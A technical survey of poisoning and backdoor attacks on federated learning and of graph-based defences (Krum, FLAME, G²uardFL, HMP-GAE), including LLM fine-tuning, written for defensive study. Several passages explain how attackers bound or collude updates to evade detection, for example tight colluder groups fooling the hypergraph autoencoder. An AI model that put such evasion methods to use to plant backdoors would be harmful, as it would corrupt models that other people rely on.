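# Graph-based and structural-anomaly defences against poisoning in federated learning, and what they assume about benign models

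## How federated learning works and how it is poisoned

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not pool. These parties, called clients, can be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which merges the results into a new shared model, called the global model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method with the photos and typed text on people's phones in mind. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google has since used it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

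Because the data stays private, the server cannot inspect the data behind a harmful update from a client. One family of defences therefore compares the updates clients send, either as a graph of similarities or as draws from a probability distribution, and discards those that do not fit. Which updates fit depends on how the models of honest, or benign, clients relate to one another, and the designers of these defences make contradictory assumptions about this. Some expect benign clients to resemble one another, while others expect benign clients to differ and attackers to look alike.

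### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model, a long vector of numbers $w_t$. Each selected client $k$ then trains on its own $n_k$ examples by stochastic gradient descent, which means taking many small steps, each of which lowers the model's error on one small batch of data. The client ends up with a vector of its own, $w_{t+1}^k$, and uploads it. The server takes a weighted average:

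$$w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples the selected clients hold, so a client with 300 examples counts three times as much as one with 100. McMahan and colleagues named this procedure Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. They also describe a simpler version, FedSGD, in which a client computes and sends one gradient (one step's worth of change) per round.

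It is often easier to work with a client's update, which is its new model minus the model it received, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The server can then add the weighted average of the updates to $w_t$. Seo, Catak and Rong (2025), in *Understanding Federated Learning from IID to Non-IID dataset*, point out that this is mathematically equivalent to averaging the models directly.

Averaging clients' neural networks works in FedAvg because every client starts each round from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images each. The average of the two was a bad model when they started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. The shared starting point also makes clients' updates comparable, since the thousandth number in each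 update is the change to the same connection from the same starting value.

### How a client poisons the model

A single malicious client can skew a plain average arbitrarily (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023, *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*). Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data, and nine of them send an update of +1 for one weight in the network. If the tenth sends −19, the average is −1 and the global model moves the wrong way.

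In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data and lets the client train as usual. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client that relabels all its apples as bananas. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training or writes the update directly, for instance by reversing its sign. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences, adds a hybrid kind, where the client trains on poisoned data and also manipulates the training or the update, sometimes enlarging the update so that it outweighs the others in the average.

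An attacker can do much more damage by controlling the update directly than by poisoning only the training data. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the effect of both attacks on plain averaging, using FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, and shares of malicious clients that they considered realistic. Data poisoning by 0.1% of the clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%. Model poisoning lowered it to 73.4%, five times the drop, with only 0.01% of the clients. The model still learned under both attacks. An unbounded update can change a single average arbitrarily, but that does not show how much damage a real attacker can do over a whole training run.

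Attacks also differ in purpose. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general, while a targeted attack makes it misclassify chosen inputs or classes. A backdoor makes the model misclassify inputs that contain a trigger but leaves it working normally on other inputs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a certain sticker on it. The trigger can also be a natural feature, such as stripes in the background of a picture of a car. Backdoors are hard to detect because the global model's accuracy doesn't reveal them, and because a client that learns the ordinary task alongside the backdoor sends an update that is partly genuine.

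Malicious clients collude when they pursue the same goal. If they are fake identities created and controlled by one party, they are called Sybils, a term from security. Colluders may all send the same vector, but they do not have to. In the distributed backdoor attack, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues include in their benchmark, the attackers split a trigger into pieces and each malicious client trains on one piece. An input with the whole trigger then activates the backdoor. Li, Ngai and Voigt describe a dispute over how many clients an attacker could plausibly control. One side argues that hacking genuine devices is expensive, which would keep the malicious share near 0.01%, while the other argues that an attacker might instead inject fake clients from simulators.

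### Comparing updates

A server can filter out bad updates in a few ways besides comparing clients' updates with one another. It can train on a small clean dataset of its own and use the result as a reference, as the defence FLTrust does. It can also have clients duplicate one another's computations. Li, Ngai and Voigt object that privacy concerns often rule out trusted data, and that duplication can, in the worst case, multiply each client's work in proportion to the number of malicious clients. Without these methods, the server has only the clients' updates to work with.

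A client's model weights carry information about its data. *Opinion Dynamics-based Coalition Formation for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous IoT Systems* (2026), which groups benign clients with similar learning problems, relies on clients with similar data tending to end up with nearby weights. This is useful for grouping, but for security it means that an update can stand out either because its sender is malicious or because its sender has unusual data.

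Two measures of likeness dominate. Euclidean distance, $\|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|$, is the straight-line distance between two updates. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposites. It and Euclidean distance can differ on which clients are most alike. For example, given the two-parameter updates $a=(3,4)$, $b=(6,8)$ and $c=(4,3)$, $a$ is closer to $b$ by cosine similarity (1 against 0.96 for $c$) but closer to $c$ by distance (about 1.4 against 5 for $b$). Because cosine similarity ignores length, an attacker can fool a filter that relies on it alone by magnifying an update without changing its direction. Li, Ngai and Voigt address this by capping the length of every update before comparing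 them.

Comparing whole models instead of updates changes their cosine similarity but not the distance between them. Distance is unaffected because the shared starting point, $w_t$, cancels. But $w_t$ is usually far larger than one round's change, so the cosine similarities between whole models are all close to 1.

With a similarity for every pair of clients, the server has a matrix. Here is an invented one for five clients:

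| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.95 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 |

It can be turned into a similarity graph with one node per client and an edge between each pair, weighted by their similarity. Many methods then drop the weak edges. With a cut-off of 0.5, the graph splits into a triangle, A–B–C, and a separate pair, D–E. Without a cut-off, the weights at each node can be added up, which gives 1.70 for A, B and C, and 1.25 for D and E. Either way, D and E look different from the rest.

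The graph doesn't show whether D and E are malicious. A defender who assumes that most clients are benign will remove them because they are the minority. A defender who assumes that Sybils are unusually similar to each other will also remove them, because their similarity is 0.95. Both would be wrong if D and E were two hospitals that treat the same rare disease. If A, B and C were the colluders, the majority rule would remove the only honest clients in the round.

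### Scoring a defence

Two rates describe how well a defence identifies malicious clients. The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of malicious clients that it flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of benign clients that it flags. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and a defence flags 18 of them along with 8 of the 80 benign ones, its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 10%.

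The effect of those rates depends on what share of clients is malicious. If only one client in 1,000 is malicious, a defence with the same rates discards about 100 benign updates in each round for a 90% chance of catching the one bad update. If the benign clients it discards are always the ones with unusual data, the global model never learns from them.

The attack success rate (ASR) measures the outcome of an attack. For a backdoor, it is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker wanted. Researchers report it alongside ordinary accuracy, since a successful backdoor leaves accuracy high. ASR need not follow TPR closely. A defence may catch nine out of ten malicious clients and still fail to stop the attack if the tenth sends a strong enough update. Another defence may flag no clients but keep the ASR low by capping the length of every update.

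### Why benign updates correlate at all

Everything so far presupposes that benign updates have some pattern from which a malicious one departs. Where such a pattern could come from is easiest to see in a deliberately simple model, offered as an illustration and not as a description of real networks. Write each benign update as a sum of three parts:

$$\Delta_i = s + d_i + e_i$$

The shared signal $s$ is the direction in which everyone's data push the model. The client-specific part $d_i$ is the extra pull of client $i$'s own data, and $e_i$ is noise from the random choice of batches. Assume that $d_i$ and $e_i$ are independent from one client to the next and favour no direction. Independent random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so when one multiplies out $\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j$ for two different clients, every term except $s\cdot s$ is close to zero.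 Let $S$ be the squared length of the signal and $V$ the squared length of the rest. Each update then has a squared length of about $S+V$, and

$$\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)\approx\frac{S}{S+V}$$

With $V=1$, the expected cosine for honest clients is 0.8 when $S=4$ and 0.2 when $S=0.25$, which may happen late in training.

The clients' data affect both quantities. Dealing out the training examples uniformly at random gives every client data from the same distribution, so the data are IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients' data are non-IID. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists differences in labels, features and quantity. Experimenters usually simulate label differences by drawing the clients' shares of each image class from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. A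 parameter $\alpha$ sets how uneven the shares are. The split is close to IID at $\alpha=100$. In Li, Ngai and Voigt's experiments with $\alpha=0.1$, every client lacked some classes entirely.

Small values of $\alpha$ reduce accuracy even without an attacker. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, Seo and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 69% to 55% as $\alpha$ shrank. *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity* (2026) attributes the same decline, and the swings in accuracy that come with it, to local updates that lean strongly towards a few classes. This corresponds to a larger $d_i$ in the simple model. Seo and colleagues also found that the cosines between clients' updates, measured layer by layer, were consistently higher with IID data.

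The client-specific part is more than noise. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) compares circuits, the parts of a network responsible for recognising a given class, and scores the overlap of two circuits from 0 to 1. Different clients' circuits overlapped by about 0.80 with IID data and by less as $\alpha$ fell. Each client's own circuits overlapped by 0.85 to 0.92 from one round to the next, however skewed the data. These are overlaps of circuits, not cosines of updates, but they suggest that a benign client can differ from its peers yet stay consistent over time.

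How similar clients' updates are depends on how the clients train as well as on their data. Li, Ngai and Voigt found that when clients had IID data and took 50 local steps each, their FedAvg updates pointed in almost identical directions. FedSGD updates, each computed from a single batch, pointed in widely varying directions, and a considerable number of pairs had negative cosines, whether or not the data were IID. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (Charles, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) used data produced by real people, such as the posts of 342,477 Stack Overflow users, and found that FedAvg updates were almost orthogonal on average. The length of the averaged update also shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of clients. This matches the simple model when $S$ is negligible, because the squared length of the average is $S+V/M$.

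So FedAvg produced the most similar updates in one study and nearly unrelated ones in the other. This is probably because many local steps average out the batch noise but also let the influence of each client's own data build up. Only the averaging matters with IID data, but with data from real users the accumulated influence can outweigh it. A defence that looks for a tight cluster of benign updates would have found one easily in the first experiment and none in the second.

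Similarity also changes during training. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks*, tracked the average cosine similarity among 20 clients, half with balanced classes and half without. It was clearly positive for the first few rounds, when most of the accuracy gain occurred, and higher among the balanced clients. Then it dropped to slightly below zero and stayed there.

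The simple model cannot produce a negative value because it treats the clients' updates as independent. Once the global model has settled, the updates roughly cancel, so each one is roughly the opposite of the sum of the others. For $K$ updates of equal length that sum to zero, the average pairwise cosine is exactly $-1/(K-1)$, or about −0.05 for 20 clients. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) shows this cancelling with two clients. The average update went to zero whether or not their data were compatible, but when the data conflicted, the clients' own updates did not shrink and even grew. In that state $S$ has vanished and only $V$ remains. Clients' data can differ without conflicting. In one compatible pair, one client had only the digits 0 to 4 and the other had only 5 to 9, and both updates shrank toward zero because a single model can fit both clients' data.

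*Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that when the average update has shrunk to noise around zero, a benign update has about an even chance of pointing away from it, and so does a malicious update that imitates such noise. The sign of an update's cosine similarity to the average then cannot distinguish benign updates from malicious ones. This argument is based on a limiting case, not a measurement, and assumes that the attacker sends noise-like updates, but it fits the late-training results.

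The effect of an attack also depends on the network and the task. Li, Ngai and Voigt tested an attack that hides within the natural spread of benign updates. It did almost no harm to a small network learning the handwritten digits of MNIST, but with FedSGD it ruined a larger one learning CIFAR-10 under nearly every defence they tried. They attributed this to the lower variance of updates on MNIST. Both the network and the dataset changed, so the comparison does not show which caused the difference, but a similarity threshold tuned on MNIST is a poor guide to the right threshold for other networks and datasets.

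## The view that benign models resemble one another

Benign clients in a round start from the same global model and train for the same task, so their updates should be similar, and a malicious update should differ from them. A server that relies on this does not need its own data or any knowledge of the attacker's goal.

A backdoor also has to move the global model somewhere that honest training would not take it. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) observe in *FLAME* that the malicious model therefore differs from benign ones in direction or length. The attacker can shrink this difference, but this weakens the attack. A defence can therefore work without catching every malicious client, as long as it removes the ones that differ most and limits what the rest can do.

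Honest updates can range from almost identical in direction to nearly orthogonal, depending on the clients' data and training. Defences that assume benign models resemble one another differ mainly in how much resemblance they need and what they do when there is less.

### Krum

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) designed Krum for distributed training in which each of many machines sends one gradient per round, as in FedSGD. Up to $f$ of the $n$ machines may be Byzantine, meaning they can send anything and collude.

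Two colluding machines can defeat the obvious rule of choosing the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose each update is a single number and five honest machines send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One colluder sends 100, which pulls the mean far from the honest updates. The other sends 17.5, which is the mean of all seven numbers. The server picks 17.5 because the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances.

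Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates. It scores each update by its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours only, a set written here as $N_i$:

$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|^2$$

The server then uses the update with the lowest score. In the example, each update has three such neighbours. The honest value 1.0 scores 0.06 and the colluder's 17.5 scores about 807. In graph terms, each update is a node with edges to its nearest neighbours, and Krum picks the node with the shortest edges. A later form, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

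Krum requires that $2f+2<n$. A colluder has at most $f-1$ accomplices, so under this condition at least two of its nearest neighbours are honest. Colluders cannot get a low score just by sending identical updates, because each update must also be close to some honest updates.

The proof that Krum works needs more than this. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution, whose mean is the true gradient, and that their spread is small compared with the length of that gradient. In the notation of the simple model above, where $S$ is the squared length of the shared signal and $V$ that of everything else, the condition is $S>\eta^2V$, with

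$$\eta(n,f)=\sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

For ten machines, two of them malicious, $\eta$ is 6, so $S$ must be more than 36 times $V$. The expected cosine between two honest updates, $S/(S+V)$, must then be above 0.97. Blanchard and colleagues note that larger batches reduce the spread, but in federated learning they reduce only the part due to batch noise, not the part due to differences between clients' data. The condition must also fail near the end of training, when the true gradient shrinks towards zero. Krum may still work when the condition fails, but the proof no longer applies.

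*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a guarantee without a minimum signal, for a slight variant of Krum and any $f<n/2$. The squared distance between the chosen update and the average of the honest ones is at most $\kappa$ times the honest updates' average squared distance from that average, where

$$\kappa=6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

With 100 clients, $\kappa$ is 6.75 if 10 are malicious, 18 if 40 are, and 153 if 49 are. The possible error grows quickly as the malicious share nears one half. It also grows in proportion to the spread of the honest updates, so the guarantee is weakest when honest clients differ most.

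Nguyen and colleagues tested Krum against constrain-and-scale, an attack that trains a backdoor while limiting how much the malicious model differs from normal ones. The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs in all three datasets, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.2% without an attack to 56.7%. Krum keeps only one client's update per round, so an attacker whose update is chosen controls the result of that round. Keeping one update also discards what the other honest clients learned, even when the chosen update is benign.

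### FLAME

FLAME defends against backdoors by filtering the models and then applying two further steps that don't rely on detecting poisoned ones. To filter the models, the server computes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every pair. It passes these distances to HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions, labels the rest as outliers and doesn't need a preset number of groups. Nguyen and colleagues set the minimum group size to $n/2+1$, so only one group can exist, and the server discards every model outside it.

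Earlier clustering defences split the clients into two groups and discarded the smaller one, which removes honest clients even when nobody is attacking. An attacker can also evade these defences by having some malicious clients send random models as decoys. The split may then put the decoys in one group and the backdoored models in the other, together with the honest ones. FLAME avoids this because it can flag malicious models as outliers even if they don't form a group. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on traffic from internet-connected devices, with 40 malicious clients out of 100 and up to eight backdoors at once. Their reported rates correspond to flagging all 40 malicious clients and only two honest ones.

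They argue that an attacker cannot change the cosine distances by enlarging an update. This is true of distances between updates, but their algorithm compares whole models. If the global model is (10, 0), an update of (0, 1) turns it by about 6 degrees, and the same update enlarged tenfold turns it by 45 degrees. In this case the difference helps the defender, because enlarging an update makes it easier to detect.

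After filtering, the server shortens, or clips, every remaining update that is longer than the median length of all the updates in the round. As long as most clients are honest, the attacker cannot push that median above the honest range. The server then averages the models and adds random noise in proportion to the median length, which is meant to mask any remaining backdoor. Noise also harms the model, and the filter helps mainly by reducing how much is needed. On the device traffic, with 40% of the clients malicious, removing the backdoor with noise alone took so much noise that ordinary accuracy fell to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

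The full defence reduced the success rate of the constrain-and-scale attack to zero on all three datasets. It lowered accuracy only slightly, to 91.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.2% without an attack.

### The benign-majority assumption

Krum and FLAME both require a benign majority. If a server compares $n$ updates in a round and $f$ of them are malicious, both assume that $f<n/2$. Krum's condition is slightly stricter and allows at most 48 malicious clients out of 100. Krum also requires the server to choose $f$ in advance, while FLAME does not.

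The assumption applies to the updates in each round, not to the whole population of clients. A random selection can by chance contain more malicious clients than benign ones, so Li, Ngai and Voigt had every client take part in every round of their experiments.

A benign majority is also not enough. Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious. The malicious clients used different proportions of poisoned data, from 5% to 20%, so that their models filled the gap between the benign models and the clearly malicious ones. With the filter alone, the backdoor worked on every triggered input. None of the models that the filter rejected were malicious, and only 33% of those it accepted were benign. These figures imply that it accepted all 80 malicious models and only about 40 of the 120 benign ones. The accepted group was still larger than half of the clients, as intended.

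The honest clients must therefore be a majority, and their updates must lie closer to one another than to the malicious updates, by whatever measure the server uses. If 60 honest clients form two groups of 30 because their data differ, 40 colluding malicious clients can be the largest group in the round.

The complete FLAME defence still reduced this attack's success rate from 100% to zero, although it identified only about five of the 80 malicious clients. It did so through clipping and noise. Nguyen and colleagues explain that malicious updates tuned to lie close to benign ones have less impact, so a little noise can remove it. This supports the idea that hiding makes an attack weaker, but it counts against using similarity to tell which clients are malicious.

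### Graph autoencoders

Krum and FLAME use a fixed measure of likeness. A graph autoencoder learns one from the updates themselves. It takes a similarity graph in which each node also has a list of features describing its client. An encoder replaces each node's features with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours', multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function. After one or more such steps, every client $i$ has a short vector, $z_i$. A decoder then tries to rebuild the graph from these vectors, typically by predicting the edge between two clients from their inner product:

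$$\hat{E}_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i\cdot z_j}}$$

Training adjusts the encoder until the predicted edges match the real ones as well as possible. Clients with similar features and the same neighbours end up with similar vectors.

Defenders can use a graph autoencoder in two ways. G²uardFL clusters the short vectors that the encoder produces, on the theory that they separate benign from malicious clients better than the raw weights do. HMP-GAE scores how well the decoder rebuilds each client's edges and treats clients with poor reconstructions as anomalies. Attackers can also use graph autoencoders to craft updates that resemble benign ones.

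### G²uardFL

In *G2uardFL*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2023) argue that raw weights are a bad basis for comparing clients because models have so many, especially language models, which store a long list of numbers for every word. They instead describe each client with summary statistics. Nineteen of these cover the whole model: nine statistics of the weights (length, minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, sum, median, and 5th and 95th percentiles), the same nine for the update, and the cosine between the client's model and the global one. Each layer adds 29 more: the same 19 for that layer alone, the cosine between the client's current and previous updates, and nine statistics of the difference between those two updates. A nine-layer network therefore has 280 numbers per client.

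The edges combine three matrices, each aimed at one kind of attack:

- The angle matrix holds the cosine similarities between the clients' models, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It targets backdoors that clients train so hard that the model's direction changes.
- The weight-length matrix holds the differences in length between the clients' models. It targets attackers who enlarge their updates.
- The update-length matrix holds the differences in length between the clients' updates. It targets attackers who cap their updates to stay near the global model. If they all use the same cap, their updates have the same length, which ties them to one another in the graph.

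The update-length matrix already departs from the view that only benign clients are alike, since it works by finding attackers who resemble one another.

The server standardises each matrix, reverses the sign of the two based on length so that larger always means more alike, and sets every below-average similarity to zero. Yu and colleagues describe these zeros as missing edges and the rest as edge strengths between 0 and 1. But their printed formula for the last step turns a similarity $x$ into $\exp(-\tanh(x))$, which is 1 when $x=0$ and falls towards 0.37 as $x$ grows, so the least similar clients get the strongest edges. This may be a misprint, since $\tanh(x)$ alone would match the description exactly, but anyone who builds the defence from the printed formula will get a graph that mostly blends each client with clients unlike it.

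The server averages the three matrices and mixes the result with the graph from earlier rounds. The earlier graph can't contribute much to the edges in Yu and colleagues' own set-up, where the server draws ten of 200 clients per round and any given pair is drawn together only about once in 440 rounds.

An encoder with two layers compresses each client's features into 32 numbers. HDBSCAN sets the number of clusters, and a standard clustering method, K-means, places their initial centres $q_j$. Every client then belongs to each cluster to some degree, depending on its distance from the centre:

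$$P_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac12\|z_i-q_j\|^2\right)}{\sum_k\exp\left(-\tfrac12\|z_i-q_k\|^2\right)}$$

Training first minimises only the reconstruction error, which is the cross-entropy between the real edges $E_{ij}$ and the predicted ones:

$$L_{\text{rec}}=-\sum_{i,j}\left[E_{ij}\log\hat{E}_{ij}+(1-E_{ij})\log(1-\hat{E}_{ij})\right]$$

It then minimises $L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda L_{\text{clus}}$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. The clustering loss $L_{\text{clus}}$ sums $-\log P_{ij}$ over clients, using the cluster each client fits best. This loss pulls clients towards their cluster's centre, which makes the clusters more distinct.

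The server still has to decide which cluster is benign. Cluster size alone is unreliable in small random samples. If 50 of 200 clients are malicious and the server samples ten per round, malicious clients outnumber the rest in about one round in 60. G²uardFL therefore keeps a benign score for every client across rounds. Each cluster's rating is the average benign score of its members plus 0.3 times its share of the round's clients. The server treats the highest-rated cluster as benign and the lowest-rated as malicious, and leaves out any in between. It also drops members of the benign cluster that have low scores or lie far from the centre. It then raises the scores of clients in the benign cluster and lowers the scores of those in the malicious cluster.

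The printed rule for changing the scores also has a flaw. Each step adds or subtracts at most half of the score's current size, so a score can shrink towards zero but never change sign. The scores start as small random numbers, so about half of the honest clients start below zero and stay there, however often they land in the benign cluster. On average the scores should still separate the two kinds of client, since negative scores move towards zero for honest clients and away from it for malicious ones. But a positive score does not show that a client has consistently been in the larger cluster, which is how Yu and colleagues interpret it.

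To remove poison from earlier rounds, the server clips all updates and averages the benign and malicious clusters separately, into models $G^+$ and $G^-$. It then moves the new global model slightly beyond $G^+$, in the direction away from $G^-$. The step size depends on the malicious cluster's share of the benign scores (in absolute value) and on the typical length of an update, multiplied by a constant of 0.01. The formula for averaging within each cluster contains another reversed sign. Yu and colleagues want clients near the cluster centre to count more, but the printed weights grow with distance from it. Their results come from their code, which may differ from the equations in these places.

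The main experiment used 200 clients with IID data, a quarter of them malicious, and the attack began only after the global model had converged. On CIFAR-10 the attackers used 3DFed, in which they plant markers in their updates and check the next global model to see whether the last attempt was accepted.

| CIFAR-10, 3DFed attack | Attack success rate | Main accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.93% | 73.71% |
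| No defence | 96.16% | 73.08% |
| FLAME | 42.34% | 73.86% |
| RFA | 19.54% | 73.58% |
| G²uardFL | 10.61% | 73.05% |

G²uardFL reduced the attack's success rate almost to that of a model that nobody had attacked. The runner-up, RFA, replaces the average of the clients' models with their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The abstract of *G2uardFL* mistakenly gives RFA's attack success rate, 19.54%, as the best rival's accuracy on the main task. RFA's accuracy was slightly higher than G²uardFL's.

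Detection does not explain this result well. G²uardFL caught 67.62% of the malicious clients on CIFAR-10. DeepSight, another defence that clusters clients, caught 90.13%, yet the attack still succeeded 73.01% of the time. Without the step that removes earlier poison, G²uardFL's detection rate rose to 97.55%. Yu and colleagues suggest that this step makes backdoors harder to plant, so malicious models look more like normal ones.

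In a separate test with a different attack, the removal step made almost no difference with IID data on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded 1.67% of the time with it and 2.22% without. With extremely uneven data ($\alpha=0.05$), the attack succeeded 1.11% of the time with the removal step and 79.44% without. Where honest clients resembled one another least, finding the malicious ones was not enough, and most of the protection came from repairing the model afterwards.

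G²uardFL still assumes that most clients are benign, but because of its benign scores, this has to hold only over the long run rather than in every round. When Yu and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded at most 3.89% of the time at shares up to 35%, and between 14% and 17% of the time at shares of 40% to 50%. At 55%, it succeeded 78.33% of the time, compared with 65% with no defence. Once the attackers are the majority, the server gradually comes to treat them as benign and pushes the global model away from the honest clients.

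### HMP-GAE

An ordinary edge joins two clients. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a hypergraph, where a single hyperedge can join several. They argue that an update may look normal beside any other single update and still not fit the pattern of a group. Their defence, HMP-GAE, protects language models that clients fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each client keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, for each adapted layer. Their product $BA$ is added to the layer's weights.

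In each round the server works as follows:

1. It computes how far each client's product $BA$ differs from the global one, adds the changes to any other trained parts, and feeds the result into a small network together with the client's vector from the previous round. The output is the client's list of features.
2. It draws one hyperedge per client, containing that client and its $s$ nearest neighbours. A client can belong to several hyperedges.
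3. It passes messages. Each hyperedge takes the average of its members' features, and each client then takes the average of the hyperedges it belongs to, with learned weights at both steps.
4. From the resulting vectors, a decoder predicts which clients share a hyperedge and which hyperedges each client belongs to.
5. It measures drift, which is the distance between a client's vector now and the vector that the current encoder produces from the previous round's data.

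Each client thus gets two reconstruction errors and a drift value. The server divides each by its median over all clients, multiplies the results by adjustable coefficients, and adds them to get a suspicion score $\zeta_k$. The client's weight in the average is proportional to its amount of data times $\exp(-\zeta_k/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight falls as the score rises. If all the coefficients and $\tau$ are 1, a typical client scores about 3. A client with twice the typical errors and drift scores 6 and gets about a twentieth of the weight of a typical client with the same amount of data. HMP-GAE therefore has no cut-off between benign and malicious clients. Its use of the amount of data is a small weakness, however, because clients can lie about how much they have. FLAME weights all clients equally for that reason.

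Li, Cai and colleagues tested it with five benign and two malicious clients over 50 rounds. The clients fine-tuned either Qwen-2.5 (about 0.5 billion parameters) or Llama-3.2 (about 1.2 billion) to sort texts by topic, with four topics in AG News and ten in Yahoo! Answers. The table gives the global model's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 50 rounds.

| Defence | AG News, Qwen | AG News, Llama | Yahoo!, Qwen | Yahoo!, Llama |
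|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 85.68 | 89.16 | 54.13 | 62.52 |
| FLTrust | 87.47 | 90.23 | 56.54 | 64.64 |
| FoolsGold | 88.00 | 89.63 | 60.40 | 65.51 |
| Graph autoencoder without message passing over hyperedges | 88.58 | 91.15 | 59.73 | 66.28 |
| HMP-GAE | 88.95 | 91.44 | 61.12 | 66.54 |

HMP-GAE came first in all four columns, beating FoolsGold, a defence that looks for clients that are too alike, by 0.72 to 1.81 percentage points. In three columns, most of that lead came from the graph autoencoder, which beat FoolsGold even without hypergraph message passing. Message passing added only 0.26 to 0.37 points in those columns. On Yahoo! Answers with Qwen, the plain graph autoencoder was 0.67 points behind FoolsGold, and message passing added 1.39 points, which put HMP-GAE ahead. Message passing had a larger effect on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On Yahoo!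 Answers with Llama, it reduced perplexity from 815 to 526.

These margins are hard to interpret because Li, Cai and colleagues do not name the attack they simulated. Their threat model specifies only that the attacker aims to maximise the rate of the wrong answers it wants, and that a malicious client's LoRA product may stray only so far from the global one. They also report no run without a defence and no run without an attack, so readers cannot tell how much damage the defences had to prevent. Because accuracy is averaged over all rounds, a one-point lead could also come from faster learning early on. FoolsGold gave one of the five honest clients a weight near zero for most of the AG News runs, which may explain some of its deficit.

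The weights the server assigned are clearer evidence. On AG News, HMP-GAE cut the weights of both malicious clients to almost zero and kept them there, while all five honest clients retained stable, positive weights. Multi-Krum occasionally readmitted the malicious clients and gave them the same weight as the honest clients it selected.

A tight group of colluders may be harder to detect. The autoencoder has no clean examples and trains in each round on the graph it is about to score, so it learns whatever regular structure is there, including the attackers'. If more than $s$ colluders send nearly identical updates, all their nearest neighbours are other colluders. If the group has exactly $s+1$ members and no honest client counts a colluder among its nearest neighbours, the colluders belong to exactly the same hyperedges, and message passing gives them identical vectors. A decoder can rebuild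 such a closed block more easily than the overlapping, lopsided neighbourhoods of honest clients with varied data. If the colluders also behave the same way in every round, their drift is low too, and all three parts of the suspicion score could then favour them.

However, one detail of the design penalises a pair of colluders linked only to each other. Li, Cai and colleagues suggest using ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, for the message-passing steps. The vectors then contain no negative numbers, so their inner products cannot be negative and the decoder never puts the chance of a link below one half. Every missing link therefore adds at least 0.69 to a client's error before averaging. The penalty shrinks as the colluding group grows, and it also applies to honest clients with few links.

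The experiment provides little evidence on this. FoolsGold also suppressed both malicious clients, which suggests that their updates were alike, and HMP-GAE still caught them. But two colluders can close themselves off from the other clients only if $s=1$, and the paper gives no value for $s$. A proper test would need a colluding group with more than $s$ members.

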